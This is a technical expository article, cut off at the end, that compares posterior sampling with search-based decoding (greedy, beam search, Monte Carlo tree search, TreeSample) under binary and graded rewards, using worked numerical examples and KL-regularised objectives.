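# Search versus posterior sampling in reward-guided language generation

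## Two ways of choosing an output that succeeds

Reward-guided generation steers a language model, while it writes, toward outputs that score well on some measure, such as a proof checker, a set of tests for a computer program, or a second model that predicts how people would rate a text. A search method looks for one output that scores best and returns it. A posterior sampler draws an output at random from the original model's distribution, shifted toward outputs that succeed. Both use the model's probabilities and the reward, and their code can look very similar, but only the sampler aims to match a whole distribution.

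### The probability of a whole output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a complete output y is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

π_ref(y) = π_ref(y₁) × π_ref(y₂ | y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

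Each output ends with an end-of-text token, so one distribution covers outputs of every length. The base model, written π_ref, is the language model before any steering.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the model supplies only this distribution, and that picking an output from it is a separate decision. Drawing each token in turn with the probability the model assigns it gives an exact random draw from the distribution over whole outputs. Another option is to look for the mode, the single most probable output, which can be very unlike a typical draw. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs, and an ordinary run has around ten tails.

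A text with high probability under the base model is typical of its kind, but not necessarily correct. The usual training objective does not include correctness, so a separate reward has to supply that criterion.

### Rewards, checkers and unfinished outputs

A reward is a function r that gives each output a number. A binary reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the program that computes it is called a checker, or verifier. For example, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) has a model write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check, and the reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Graded rewards take many values. They usually come from a reward model, a network that is trained on human judgements of which of two texts is better and that makes mistakes.

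To compare the two methods, suppose a prompt asks for a short program and a test suite decides whether it works. The base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 to four working programs, A, B, C and D. Programs that fail have a total probability of 0.70, so one call to the base model succeeds 30% of the time.

Suppose every program the same model writes opens with either "sort" or "loop", and that the base model chooses "sort" with probability 0.40 and "loop" with probability 0.60. Programs A and D open with "sort", and B and C with "loop". Of the 0.40 on "sort", 0.15 leads to a working program, so an output that starts with "sort" has a 0.375 chance of succeeding. For "loop", the chance is 0.15 out of 0.60, or 0.25. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defines the value of a partial output as the probability that the base model, continuing from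 there, will finish successfully. The value function gives this probability for every partial output. It averages over what the base model would write next, whereas the chance of success under the best possible continuation would be 1 for both openings.

Exact values are rarely available because computing one means summing over every way the text could continue. Instead, people train a network, called a process reward model, to score partial outputs, and often treat it as an imperfect value function.

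### Conditioning on success

The natural way to combine a base model with a checker is to ask which outputs the base model would have produced, given that it succeeded. Bayes' rule answers this. For a binary reward,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × r(y) / s,

where s is the base model's success rate, 0.30 in the example. Failing programs drop to zero and each working program's probability goes up by the same factor, 1/0.30. This is the success-conditioned distribution, or posterior. It gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.333, 0.267, 0.233 and 0.167.

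A posterior sampler called thirty times returns A about ten times, B eight, C seven and D five. A perfect mode-finder, which always finds the posterior's most probable output, returns A thirty times. Neither returns a failing program. All four passing programs score 1 on the checker, so the mode-finder returns A only because the base model gives it the highest probability of the four. A need not be the base model's most probable output overall. If one of the failing programs had probability 0.15, for example, that program would be.

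The simplest way to sample from the posterior is to draw from the base model until the checker returns 1, which here takes a little over three attempts on average. It becomes hopeless when success is rare. The value function offers a way to sample without discarding whole outputs. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use the fact that the posterior's own next-token probabilities are the base model's, reweighted by value:

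π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) × V(text so far, next token)

At the first token, this gives "sort" a weight of 0.40 × 0.375 = 0.15 and "loop" a weight of 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the posterior picks each opening half the time. After "sort", program A has conditional probability 0.25 under the base model and D has 0.125. Both have value 1, so A is chosen two-thirds of the time. Its overall probability is 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.333, which matches its posterior probability. With exact values, sampling one token at a time this way gives exactly the posterior distribution over whole programs.

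All this assumes that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same output. Russo gives an example of what happens when it doesn't. A gambler picks at random between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The gambler chose the better machine in 50.5% of the successful plays. Imitating those choices raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, while always playing the better machine would raise it to 0.505. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed test suite, but it does when the reward is a thumbs-up from whichever user happens to be online. Conditioning on success can then miss most of the available improvement, although Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate.

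### Graded rewards and the KL-regularised objective

When rewards are graded there is no clean event called success to condition on. The usual substitute is the tilted distribution, which multiplies each base probability by an exponential in the reward:

p_β(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The positive number β controls how much the reward shifts the base model's distribution, from very little when β is large to a lot when β is small. The value of a partial output becomes the expected tilt, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions, and the reweighting rule above applies unchanged.

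The exponential form looks arbitrary, but it is the solution of an optimisation problem that people had already been using to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model to raise its expected reward and charge it a penalty for moving away from where it started. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution q has moved from another:

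KL(q ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / π_ref(y) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. The KL-regularised objective is then

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(q ‖ π_ref),

the expected reward of outputs drawn from q, minus β times the distance from the base model.

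Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that the tilted distribution maximises J. Write out the divergence of any q from p_β:

KL(q ‖ p_β) = log Z − E_q[r(y)]/β + KL(q ‖ π_ref) = log Z − J(q)/β

Rearranging,

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p_β)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when q equals p_β. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum, and J is lower for any other distribution by exactly β times its divergence from p_β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus. Its appendix sets the derivative of J with respect to each q(y) to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and solves for log q(y).

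Rohatgi and colleagues apply the training objective to generation. They keep the base model's weights fixed and aim to draw an output from p_β for the given prompt. The goal is therefore to approximate a distribution, even if the user sees only one draw from it.

### What happens as the penalty shrinks

Search is the limit of penalised reward maximisation as the penalty weight β goes to 0 for some rewards, but not for binary rewards. Where it is the limit, removing the penalty leaves only the task of finding the output with the highest reward.

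We can compare two rewards on the same four working programs. The binary reward is whether a program passes the test suite. The graded reward is a hypothetical reviewer's score, which is 1.0 for D, 0.9 for the other three working programs, and 0 for every failing program. For each reward, the table shows the probabilities of A, of D, and of all failing programs together under the tilted distribution.

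| β | Binary: A | Binary: D | Binary: failing | Graded: A | Graded: D | Graded: failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.462 | 0.170 | 0.094 | 0.482 |
| 0.2 | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.015 | 0.294 | 0.242 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.259 | 0.352 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.161 | 0.596 | 0.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.967 | 0.000 |
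| → 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the binary reward, the tilt multiplies the weight of every working program by the same factor, exp(1/β). Shrinking β therefore lowers the probability of the failing programs but leaves A exactly twice as probable as D, and the limit as β approaches 0 is the success-conditioned distribution. Under the graded reward, D has a lead of 0.1, which the tilt turns into a factor of exp(0.1/β), about 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 148 at β = 0.02. In this case D's probability approaches 1 in the limit, even though D was the least probable working program before the tilt.

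Setting β to exactly 0 differs from letting it approach 0. At 0, the binary objective is just the probability of success, so every distribution confined to working programs reaches the maximum of 1, including always returning A, always returning D, and the posterior. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that in training, too, the plain binary objective depends only on the total probability of correct outputs, not on how it is divided among them. Among distributions that always succeed, any positive β favours the one nearest the base model, which Dymetman proves is the posterior. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/s), or 1.20 nats in the example, against 2.30 for always returning A.

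Dymetman also derives how the success rate depends on β. To reach 90% success, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. The same β can therefore produce different success rates on different prompts, and comparing methods at the same β is not very informative unless the base success rates are also similar.

Models trained with binary rewards still lose variety, often badly. Kruszewski and colleagues drew sixteen proofs of one theorem from a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and all sixteen were identical. That run used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective discouraged the loss of variety. They attribute the loss to how training approximates the target rather than to the target itself, and Dymetman shows how it can happen even with a penalty. In his toy problem there are 27 three-token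 sequences, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the posterior. As the penalty weight β shrinks, any gain in success rate eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. At β = 0.2 the trained model has 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it has 97% on a single one. The same limited model could approximate the posterior better, but that approximation scores lower on the objective.

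In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to the target distribution instead. They start from the same fact, that correct outputs keep their relative probabilities. If the base model had given A a probability of 0.27 and the other three programs 0.01 each, the posterior would return A nine times in ten, whatever the value of β. They propose raising the reward of good but improbable outputs. With the original probabilities in the four-program example, raising D's reward by β log 2 would make it as probable as A.

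The two diagnoses are more compatible than their wording suggests. If the base model's successful outputs are varied, the posterior is varied too, and a collapsed model has failed to match it. But even a perfect sampler will look repetitive if the base model already favours one solution. Mathematically, a small β cannot by itself narrow the optimum to one of several equally rewarded outputs.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

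The view of this as inference goes back to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which treats the base model as a prior, the reward as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. With a binary reward, the evidence is literally the event that the checker returned 1. For graded rewards, Korbak and colleagues introduce an imaginary event whose probability, given an output, is the exponential of its reward (they shift rewards so that none is above zero). One can picture this event as a pass from a checker that decides partly at random. In the reviewer's example at β = 0.1, the checker would pass D every time, the other working programs 37% of the time and a failing program about once in 22,000 tries. Conditioning the base model on a pass from this checker gives exactly the β = 0.1 row of the table.

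Treating generation as posterior sampling is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. Fine-tuning does the second by adjusting the model's weights until the model resembles the posterior, while decoding-time methods leave the model unchanged and alter how it generates. Either step can go wrong without the other, as the dispute over lost diversity illustrates.

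Korbak and colleagues also make the stronger claim that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that generates only the top-scoring output. Readers disputed this in comments on an online version of the paper, titled *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. One commenter argued that a model should pick whatever looks best given its beliefs rather than act randomly, and that anyone who wants ten different outputs should make the reward favour variety. Another replied that feedback on hard tasks may never be good enough to optimise freely, in which case staying near the base model protects against bad feedback.

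The objection seems right for a single call with a checker that makes no mistakes. Always returning A is then as good as drawing from the posterior, because both always work. The choice matters once those conditions fail. Diversity matters to someone who wants many different solutions, since the mode-finder gives one and the sampler gives four. Calibration matters to someone who reads the frequency of an answer as a measure of confidence. If the reward contains errors, a procedure that searches for the highest score may find them faster than one that stays close to the base model. There is also the theoretical question of whether a guided decoder that returns one best output solves the KL-regularised objective at all.

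## What greedy decoding, beam search and tree search return

A decoder that returns a single output has usually maximised some quantity, but not always the reward or the posterior probability. That quantity depends on how the decoder scores unfinished outputs and which ones it discards.

### Three scores for an unfinished output

A left-to-right decoder has to compare unfinished outputs, or prefixes, before any of them has received a reward. It can score a prefix by its base likelihood π_ref(prefix), which is its probability under the base model, or by its value V(prefix), which is the probability that the base model succeeds when continuing from it. It can also use the product of the two as a joint score, which is the probability that the base model writes the prefix and then succeeds. Dividing the joint score by the base model's overall success rate s gives the prefix's probability under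 the posterior.

These scores have different maxima over complete outputs. The likelihood is highest at the base model's mode, whether or not that output is correct. The value of a complete output is its reward, so with a binary reward every successful output ties at 1. The joint score is highest at the posterior's mode, which is the successful output with the highest likelihood. A search by likelihood alone or by value alone optimizes a different score, so it finds that output only by chance.

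In the four-program example, suppose the base model's mode is a failing program, E, which opens with "loop" and has probability 0.15. For each score, the table gives the values of the two openings, the highest-scoring complete program, and the program a greedy decoder reaches by taking the better opening and then the best program after it.

| Score | "sort" | "loop" | Best complete program | Greedy choice |
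|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base likelihood | 0.40 | 0.60 | E (fails) | E (fails) |
| Value | 0.375 | 0.25 | A, B, C and D tie | A or D |
| Joint score | 0.15 | 0.15 | A | A or B |

The joint score has the right maximum, but greedy decoding can still miss it. An opening's joint score is the total probability of all the successful programs that start with it, which is 0.10 + 0.05 for "sort" and 0.08 + 0.07 for "loop". The two openings therefore tie at 0.15, and a decoder that picks "loop" ends with B instead of A. To be sure of finding A, the decoder would need the probability of the single best successful program that starts with each opening, and it can't get those values (0.10 for "sort" and 0.08 for "loop") from the sums.

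### Greedy decoding and beam search on likelihood

Ordinary greedy decoding uses the likelihood, appending the most probable next token at each step until it reaches the end-of-text token. But the full output may not be the most probable one. If E had opened with "sort", E would still have been the most probable output, but greedy decoding would have chosen "loop" as the first token and missed it.

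*If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (Meister et al., 2020) shows which objective greedy decoding maximises. The objective is the log-likelihood of the whole output minus a penalty, with weight λ, for steps that depart from the locally best token. At λ = 0 the maximum is the mode. As λ grows without limit, the penalty for any departure outweighs any gain in log-likelihood, and the maximum is the greedy output. The paper proves a similar result for beam search, with a set of outputs in place of one.

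Beam search keeps several prefixes alive at once. For a beam of width W it works as follows:

1. Start with the prompt alone.
2. Extend every prefix in the beam by every possible next token, or by a sample of tokens if the vocabulary is too large.
3. Score the extended prefixes, keep the best W and delete the rest.
4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

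Greedy decoding is beam search with width W = 1. When the score is likelihood, a wider beam usually finds more probable outputs than greedy decoding, but the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) points out that it still doesn't guarantee the most probable one. An output has to rank near the top at almost every length to stay in the beam. An output that begins with an unlikely token can therefore drop out early, even if every later token is almost certain and its total probability is high. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the outputs that remain as a thin, high-probability region of the possible continuations.

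The output of beam search also depends on its stopping rule. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used software libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers, stop as soon as the number of finished outputs equals the beam width. They return the most probable of these and discard every unfinished prefix, even one that might have led to a more probable output.

One way to add a reward to beam search is to keep ranking partial outputs by likelihood and use the reward only to choose among the complete outputs. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version. The search returns the highest-reward output among the few that the beam kept, but the beam may already have dropped a correct output because its opening was improbable.

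In their setting, the decoder has no direct access to the model's probabilities and estimates them from N sampled tokens at each prefix. They construct a case in which beam search loses the correct output at least half the time if N is C²/16 or less, where 1/C is the base model's probability of the correct token at each step. If that probability is 1%, the limit is 625 samples per prefix. Beam search fails because there are so many rare tokens that a few turn up in any sample, look more probable than they are and take the correct prefix's place in the beam. This is a worst case, because the construction needs far more than 50⁴ (about six million) possible tokens, and real vocabularies have tens of thousands.

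He and colleagues reduce the requirement to roughly C samples by discarding tokens whose estimated probability is low. Their guarantee assumes that, at every length, the correct prefix is more likely than any rival prefix of the same length, by a margin that grows with the length. This strong assumption makes the correct output the base model's mode and the correct token the most probable one at every step, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would also find it. They prove that, without the assumption, a beam of width one in some cases discards the correct output at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

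### Greedy choice by value always succeeds

The other way to use a reward is to rank the prefixes themselves by value. With a binary reward and exact values, a greedy decoder that always takes the token with the highest value is certain to succeed. The proof needs only the fact that the value of a prefix is an average over its possible next tokens a:

V(prefix) = Σ_a π_ref(a | prefix) × V(prefix, a)

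A prefix's value is the average of the values of its possible next tokens, so the best next token has a value at least as high as the prefix. The decoder starts at V = s, the base model's success rate, and the value never falls. A complete output has value 0 or 1, so if s is above zero and outputs have a maximum length, the decoder finishes at 1. In the example, the value rises from 0.30 to 0.375 at "sort" and then to 1.

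With exact values and a faultless checker, any rule that avoids tokens of value zero will always succeed, because a prefix with positive value has at least one possible next token with positive value. Such rules include greedy choice by the joint score and posterior sampling, and they differ only in which successful output they return. The guarantee disappears when a learned model supplies the scores. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows that a beam can then fill entirely with dead ends.

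Value-greedy decoding can return an output that is very untypical of the posterior. Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.99 to token a and 0.01 to token b, and that outputs succeed half the time after a and always after b. Value-greedy decoding picks b because it has the higher success rate. The joint scores are 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 for a and 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01 for b, for a total success rate of 0.505. The posterior, which is the distribution of the base model's successful outputs, therefore assigns about 98% to a and 2% to b.

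The effect compounds over a longer text. If a text contains ten such choices, and each part has to work for the whole to succeed, the greedy decoder picks b all ten times. The posterior gives that combination a probability below 10⁻¹⁷, and about 82% of posterior draws contain no b at all. For a single choice, always picking b puts the decoder 4.61 nats from the base model, while the posterior is 0.68 nats from it.

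Always choosing b can do harm if its low probability under the base model reflects something the checker doesn't measure, such as whether the program is maintainable.

Greedy choice by the joint score picks a, the choice that begins 98% of successful outputs, but this may lead away from the posterior's mode. Suppose b leads to exactly one output, while a leads to a thousand successful outputs of equal probability. The output after b then has a posterior probability of about 0.02, and each of the thousand has about 0.001, so the most likely successful output begins with b. A perfect search for the posterior's mode would return that output, and a posterior sampler would return it about once in fifty draws.

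### How beam search fails with exact values

With graded rewards, exact values no longer make beam search reliable. The value of a prefix is now its expected reward under the base model. In a counterexample from Rohatgi and colleagues, a beam search guided by exact values does much worse at maximising reward than a sampler does. The outputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the base model gives every string the same probability. For strings of length 20, there are 1,048,576 possible outputs, which fall into three kinds.

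| Strings | Number | Reward | Value of their prefixes, up to token 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 1 | 524,288 | 1/512 | 1/512 |
| Start with 0 and end in ten zeros | 512 | 1 | 1/1024 |
| Start with 0 and end in anything else | 523,776 | 0 | 1/1024 |

The best strings all start with 0, but few strings that start with 0 are good, and the first ten tokens don't show which ones are. A prefix of that length that starts with 0 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leading to a string that ends in ten zeros, so its value is half that of a prefix that starts with 1. At length ten, all 512 prefixes that start with 1 outrank every prefix that starts with 0. A beam of width 512 or less therefore drops every prefix that could lead to a reward of 1, and it finishes with a reward of 1/512.

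The sampler draws each string with probability proportional to its base probability times its reward. If the reward is the chance that a partly random checker passes the string, this distribution is the posterior given a pass. The first token has weight 1/1024 for 0 and 1/512 for 1, so the sampler starts with 0 one time in three. When it does, it always gets the full reward, because from the eleventh token on, choosing 1 would reduce the value to zero, so it always chooses 0. Its average reward is slightly above 1/3, about 171 times what beam search gets. Ten draws contain at least one string with reward 1 about 98% of the time.

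This doesn't contradict the proof for binary rewards. The value never falls along the greedy path here either. It starts at about 0.0015, rises to 1/512, or about 0.0020, at the first token and stays there. In general, the proof guarantees a final reward no lower than the base model's average. When that average is above zero and the reward is binary, the final reward must be 1, the maximum. With the graded reward here, 1/512 is enough to meet the guarantee.

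Ranking by joint score would not help either, because all prefixes of the same length have the same likelihood here, so the order is the same as when ranking by value. The strings with reward 1 are the most probable individual strings under the sampler's distribution, but the beam drops them because the poor strings are far more numerous and have more total probability.

Rohatgi and colleagues also give a version for the KL-regularised objective, in which strings that start with 1 have reward 1/2 and the value is the expected tilt. For strings of length 20 their β is about 0.08, so the tilt is 262,144 for reward 1 and 512 for reward 1/2. A prefix that starts with 1 has value 512, while one that starts with 0 has value 257 because only one continuation in 1,024 has the large tilt. Beam search makes the same mistake and returns a string with reward 1/2, while the tilted distribution has an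 average reward of about 0.67. The tilted distribution scores about 0.48 on the KL-regularised objective J, and a beam search that always returns the same string scores about −0.61.

The problem goes away when β is below about 0.072. The rare large tilts then outweigh the common small ones, so even greedy decoding starts with 0. As β approaches 0, β log V approaches the highest reward still attainable from the prefix, and ranking prefixes by that reward finds a best output at any beam width. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that people use the average instead because they can estimate it by sampling many completions from the base model and training a network on the results.

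With graded rewards, either search or posterior sampling can get the higher average reward, depending on the problem, even when both use exact values. For example, if there are two equally likely one-token outputs with rewards 1 and 0.5, greedy choice always gets 1, while sampling in proportion to reward averages 0.83.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Beam search never returns to a prefix that it has deleted. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it keeps the prefixes it has examined in a tree. For each possible next token a after a text s, the tree records how often the search has taken that token, N(s, a), and the average value it has found there, Q(s, a). AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, chooses its moves with a search of this kind. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, adapted it to text. To choose one token,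 their decoder runs a fixed number of simulations, and each simulation has four stages:

1. Selection. Starting from the current text, the search moves down the tree. At each prefix it takes the token with the highest selection score.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a prefix that it has not examined before, it adds the most probable next tokens to the tree as new branches.
3. Evaluation. A value network estimates the value of the new prefix. If the text is complete, the decoder uses the actual reward.
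4. Backup. The search carries this number back up the path to the current text, adds one to each count along the way and updates each average.

The selection score is

Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where π is the language model's own distribution, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and c is a constant. The first term favours tokens that have done well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for tokens that the model considers probable and the search has rarely tried. Liu and colleagues found that the starting value of Q matters. Values in their models could be in the tens, and if new branches started at zero, the first branch to receive a high value could keep all later visits, so that the search collapsed into greedy decoding. They start each new branch at its parent's value instead.

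Search changes the value of a token because it changes how later tokens are chosen. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with a small one-player game. Going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. A player who moves at random averages −0.5 after going right, so a player who chooses greedily by that average goes left and scores 1. The paper's search algorithm, a fast variant of AlphaZero's, works backward from the end of the game. With 1,003 simulations, it gives the move that scores 2 a probability of 99.6%, which raises the estimated value of going right to 1.98. It then goes right with probability 98.4%.

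The average over the model's continuations has moved close to the value of the best continuation, which is the quantity beam search lacked in the counterexample. In that problem, tree search would also keep visiting strings that start with 0, because its exploration bonus prevents it from permanently abandoning any branch. With enough simulations it can find the strings that beam search discards, although this may take a lot of compute.

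### What the visit counts approximate

After the last simulation, the decoder usually chooses its token by the visit counts, not by the values. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that these counts approximately solve a problem that looks a lot like the KL-regularised objective. After N simulations, the shares of visits are close to the distribution q over next tokens that maximises

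Σ_a q(a) Q(a) − λ_N × KL(π ‖ q), with λ_N = c√N / (K + N),

where K is the number of available tokens. The weight λ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a short search stays near the model's own distribution and a long one follows the values.

The reason is in the selection score. Grill and colleagues prove that the token with the highest selection score is the one whose count, if it grew slightly, would raise this objective the most. Each simulation is therefore a small step uphill. Frankston and Howard add that at the optimum all the selection scores are equal, which gives the solution

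q(a) = λ_N × π(a) / (u − Q(a)),

where the number u makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the Q values stay fixed, the actual visit shares differ from this solution by at most (K − 1)/(K + N). For a game with a few dozen moves and a thousand simulations, that is a close match. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 50 simulations the bound is almost 1 and says nothing, which is one reason to expand only the most probable tokens. UCT, an older selection rule, has a similar result with a different measure of divergence.

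Even with exact values, the visit shares differ from the posterior probabilities. For tokens a and b above, with c = 1, the formula gives b about 48% of the visits after 10 simulations, 81% after 100, 94% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. The posterior probability of b is 2%. More simulations therefore move the visit shares further from the posterior and closer to the greedy choice by value.

This objective also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from alignment training, which uses KL(q ‖ π), so inferior tokens disappear more slowly. After 1,000 simulations, token a still has about 6% of the visits, whereas KL(q ‖ π) with the same weight would give it a share of about 1 in 77,000. The search keeps returning to inferior options, at a rate that falls only as 1/√N.

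The last step determines whether any of this spread reaches the output. Liu and colleagues write the final choice as a draw with probabilities proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, the decoder samples tokens in proportion to their visits. As τ approaches 0, it always takes the most-visited token. After 100 simulations in the a/b example, the decoder returns a about one time in five at τ = 1 and never returns it as τ approaches 0.

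AlphaZero uses both settings. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), it samples the first 30 moves of each training game according to visit counts, to encourage exploration, and then plays the most-visited move. In all final evaluations, it plays the most-visited move from the start. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains that, in training, the network learns from how the search divided its visits among the moves as well as from the move it played.

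Sampling from visit counts produces a distribution over texts, but its spread depends on c and on the number of simulations. Grill and colleagues also found that with few simulations, the counts are a noisy approximation of their target distribution. Replacing the counts with the exact target distribution in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, improved results on the video game Ms. Pac-Man a great deal at 5 simulations per move and only slightly at 50.

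### A tree search that samples

A tree search can target the posterior if it uses a different calculation. The posterior's token probabilities solve an optimization problem much like Grill and colleagues', but with log V(a) in place of Q(a), KL(q ‖ π) as the divergence, and a penalty weight fixed at 1. The solution is π(a) × V(a), rescaled to sum to 1, which is the exact rule for sampling from the posterior.

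TreeSample, which Buesing, Heess and Weber (2019) introduced in *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, works along these lines. It builds a tree with a selection rule much like AlphaZero's, so it also spends most of its effort on promising branches. The difference lies in the backup. Where an ordinary tree search carries averages or maxima up the tree, TreeSample adds up probability:

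Q(prefix, a) = R(prefix, a) + log Σ_b exp Q(prefix + a, b)

The sum is over the tokens b that could follow a. For a language model with a binary reward, R would be the log-probability of token a. At the end of the text, R would also include the log of the reward, which is minus infinity for a failure. TreeSample produces an output by moving down the finished tree and drawing each token with probability proportional to exp Q.

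In the four-program example, the backup gives each opening the log of its joint score, log 0.15, so TreeSample picks each opening half the time, as the posterior does. If the backup used a maximum instead of a sum, "sort" would get log 0.10 and "loop" would get log 0.08, and always following the larger number would lead to A. On a complete tree, using the sum and drawing at random samples exactly from the posterior, while using the maximum and choosing greedily finds the most likely successful output. For tokens a and b, more computation brings TreeSample's probabilities closer to 98% and 2%.

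Buesing and colleagues proved that TreeSample matches its target distribution exactly when the budget covers the whole tree. They tested smaller budgets on artificial distributions over ten variables with five possible values each, or about ten million combinations. With 10,000 evaluations, TreeSample's KL divergence from the target averaged 0.53, compared with 1.94 for sequential Monte Carlo, which needed about thirty times the budget to do equally well. When they shuffled the order of the variables, so that early choices could lead to dead ends, the divergence was 3.41 for TreeSample and 7.08 for sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo did better on very short sequences with many options at each step.

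The implications for language are unclear. Texts are long, which favours TreeSample, but even a 20-token text has around 10⁹⁴ possible versions with a vocabulary of 50,000, and any tree small enough to build covers almost none of them. TreeSample relies on default values outside the tree, so their quality would matter a great deal.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate an image or text by removing noise in many small steps. Its algorithm can either sample or search. The sampling version draws branches with probabilities that depend on their values, and it converges to the tilted distribution as the number of simulations grows. The search version, which requires very little change to the code, keeps the same backup but selects branches greedily and returns one output with a high reward.

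### What visit counts miss in language

A tree search over text gives each wording of an idea its own branch and its own visit count, whereas in chess different moves are usually different ideas. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this count fragmentation in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. In one of their examples, taken from a model's attempts at an algebra problem, two branches make the same substitution in different words and reach the same quadratic equation, while a third uses a different method. The search has visited the first branch eight times and the other two once each, so standard UCT treats the second and third as equally unexplored, even though the second repeats the first branch's method.

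Keeping separate counts for equivalent options increases regret, the total reward that a search loses by not always choosing the best option. In the simplest model, the search repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options that fall into groups. All options in a group have the same average reward, and only one option is the best. If every inferior group contains m equivalent options, separate counts lead in the long run to m times as much regret as shared counts, because the search has to learn that a strategy is poor once for every way of wording it. A similar result has been proved for search in a tree.

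The theorem applies to UCT, whose exploration bonus ignores the model's probabilities. AlphaZero's rule may be less affected, because in Grill and colleagues' solution a token's share of visits is proportional to its probability under the model. If one option were split into ten equally good wordings, each with a tenth of its probability, their combined share of visits would stay about the same, as long as there were many more simulations than branches.

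Zhang and colleagues train a small network on the language model's internal representations so that related branches share counts. Every time the search produces a representation, they pair it with a new list of random +1s and −1s and train the network to predict the list. Because the lists are random, the network's best prediction for a representation that has come up n times is the average of its n lists. The mean square of that average is about 1/n, so the search uses the inverse of the prediction's mean square as its count. Similar representations get similar predictions, and therefore similar counts.

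Replacing ordinary counts with learned ones at inference, while keeping the language model fixed, raised average accuracy on five mathematics competitions from 29.0% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. The gains were only about half a percentage point on seven question-answering benchmarks that require looking things up. Searches on those benchmarks had fewer real alternatives, with an average of 1.8 effective branches at the first step, compared with 4.1 in mathematics.

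The learned counts track meaning only loosely, with a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.36 with a standard measure of text similarity. After sixteen updates on one branch, the counts rose by 5.5% for other branches with the same reasoning and fell by 3.2% for branches with different reasoning. Zhang and colleagues freeze the network at inference, so a branch's count reflects how familiar its reasoning was in training and doesn't change as the search visits it. The gains at inference must therefore come from a preference for reasoning that was rare in training, rather than from the theorem's mechanism, in which branches share visits during a search.

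## When guided decoding solves the KL-regularised objective

Guided decoding keeps a model's weights fixed and applies a reward while the model writes. In principle, it can achieve the same result as KL-regularised training. The objective J depends only on the distribution of outputs, so a decoder that samples exactly from the tilted distribution maximises J. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. Developers often present guided decoding as a substitute for KL-regularised training, but many guided decoders use a different rule from the one that would sample exactly from the tilted distribution.

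### The exact token rule

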